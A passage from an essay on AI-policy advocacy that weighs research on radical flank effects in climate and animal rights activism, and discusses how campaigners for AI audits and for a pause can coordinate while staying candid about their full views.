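| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in each one radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly half as much as the average drop in the carbon tax experiments. A radical agenda had no detectable effect on that support. In the climate experiment, a rough calculation from the published averages puts its effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3.

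In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group itself fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical, and from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was. This is discouraging for a group that wants to demand a pause peacefully, because it may lose much of its own support without making the advocates of audits look any better. But the radical group in the experiment didn't make the moderates look worse either, which is what moderates usually fear.

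Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory by studying a protest in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the rise tended to be larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. James Ozden, one of the researchers, called the mechanism "a good-cop, bad-cop approach" in an interview with Grist.

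This study had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the blockade and climate change in general, which could explain at least part of the link. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was also not associated with greater support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative, though that could be chance. Friends of the Earth may therefore have gained supporters without making any law more likely to pass.

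Other studies have found mixed effects. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested reactions to a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455 people). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment but reduced support for the radicals in the American one. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the disruptive group Last Generation increased, support for the more moderate Fridays for Future rose in the articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments at right-leaning ones. Neither change appeared over longer periods.

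Radical tactics seem to mainly harm the people who use them. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. In a survey experiment by Joly, people disliked obstructive protests but did not support the activists' goals significantly less. Governments may react more strongly than the public. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* notes that several countries have passed stricter protest laws in response to climate activism.

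### How far these results carry over to AI

The contrast effect depends on people seeing two separate groups. Many people in Britain already knew Friends of the Earth when Just Stop Oil appeared, but few voters could name an organisation that campaigns for AI audits, let alone distinguish it from one that wants a pause. Opponents could easily persuade them that everyone who worries about AI belongs to one movement. Simpson and colleagues expect that belief to weaken the effect and possibly reverse it.

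The German result is especially concerning for AI because support for regulating it still crosses party lines, as the unanimous vote in the Illinois House showed. A tactic that pleases the left and annoys the right would do more harm in AI policy than in climate politics, where the two sides were already divided.

The comparison may be too pessimistic about bold demands. Ending all use of fossil fuels within a year or giving up animal products would upend most people's lives. A pause in the development of more capable AI would leave people with the systems they already use, so voters may find it less radical. Several heads of AI companies have also endorsed a slower pace. A group that demands a pause may therefore lose less support than the radical agendas did in the experiments, but these differences don't show that it would lose none.

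### Stating the full view while working for less

Holden Karnofsky took a middle course in a 2023 essay, written while he was helping to get AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI systems more capable and on building more of the hardware most useful for training them. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people built advanced AI soon on something like the current path.

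He nevertheless promoted the companies' voluntary policies, because people who disagreed with him about the risk could support them too. They could agree that certain dangers would justify a pause without agreeing that only those dangers would. He also said that regulation would still be necessary, and that it should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He thought it was wrong to oppose an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution.

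Karnofsky preferred a pause but did not think he had to campaign for one. He feared that campaigners might instead win a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that allowed other improvements to continue. When the ban ended, progress might be faster than if there had never been a pause. This seems a legitimate reason to campaign for something else, and he misled nobody because he explained it. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

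Candour could defeat the modest measure, because opponents can quote the essay and say that responsible scaling policies are a first step towards shutting down the industry. But in the carbon tax experiment, telling people how little the nudge would achieve restored support for the tax without reducing support for the nudge. This is limited evidence, since the policy was imaginary and had no organised opponents, but it suggests that people can support a measure while knowing that it is too weak.

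Reformers also have to be candid with the people who might otherwise be misled. Readers of Karnofsky's essay knew that he thought voluntary policies insufficient. Many more people heard about Anthropic's policy from the company, and Karnofsky later accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that its pledge to pause was binding. One person's frank essay doesn't correct an institution's public message, so an organisation that supports a weak reform should say in its statement of support what the reform leaves undone.

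Some people state only the pragmatic half of their view. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader described people who wish AI development would stop but see many difficulties in stopping it well. They end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with safeguards. This may all be defensible, but the listener never learns that the speaker would stop if there were a good way to do it. Another participant admitted having sometimes made this mistake and now tries to mention the wish to stop as well.

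### Insiders and outside campaigners

Movements can also divide the work, with some people negotiating over what can pass while others campaign for what they think is right. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people in AI safety have mostly worked behind the scenes. After the veto of SB 1047, some campaigners argued that this approach had failed, and that the field needed to recruit in unions, churches and town halls until politicians had to treat a pause as a serious option.

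PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning for a pause in AI development, says a member of the European Parliament told its campaigners that she agreed with them but could not act without public support (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). If she was sincere, a few thousand letters from constituents might have helped her where another private briefing would not. PauseAI reports this while arguing that it deserves support, but the problem she described is common among politicians.

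The movement is still small. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one planned data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is slightly unfair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, but it is consistent with the British trial, in which people were more willing to act on environmental damage than on extinction.

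Outside campaigners can also create risks that insiders do not control. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat by an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Peacefully demanding a pause should not make a group answerable for such a threat. Opponents may still equate the demand with the threat, which gives campaigners with bold demands an extra reason to be strict about their tactics.

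Insiders and campaigners can divide the work honestly, but each side has to avoid certain statements. An insider need not raise her views on extinction in every meeting, but if a legislator asks her whether the bill is enough and she thinks it isn't, she should say so. She should not call a pause ridiculous when she privately wants one. If she speaks for an employer that forbids her to give her own opinion, she can say that she is giving her employer's. A campaigner should not claim that all experts share his demand, or accuse an insider of selling out when they disagree only about what can pass.

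The two sides also need to be honest about their relationship. The good cop and the bad cop deceive a suspect because he doesn't know they are working together. A legislator who hears from an audit group and a pause group is not misled if they really disagree, but she is if they share an aim and a funder and have agreed that one will sound extreme to make the other sound moderate.

Campaigns that start from local harms face a similar test. The founder who reported the British trial suggests drawing people in through concerns such as data centres and children's chatbots, then broadening their understanding, and says allies can be useful without sharing one's beliefs. This is ordinary coalition politics if the organisers care about those harms and say what else they want. One PauseAI campaigner had hoped that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, as people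 who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals, but decided after about a year that this was a bad strategy. Whether or not the strategy works, residents should be able to find out before they sign a petition about their water bills whether the organisers intend to count their names as support for a pause.
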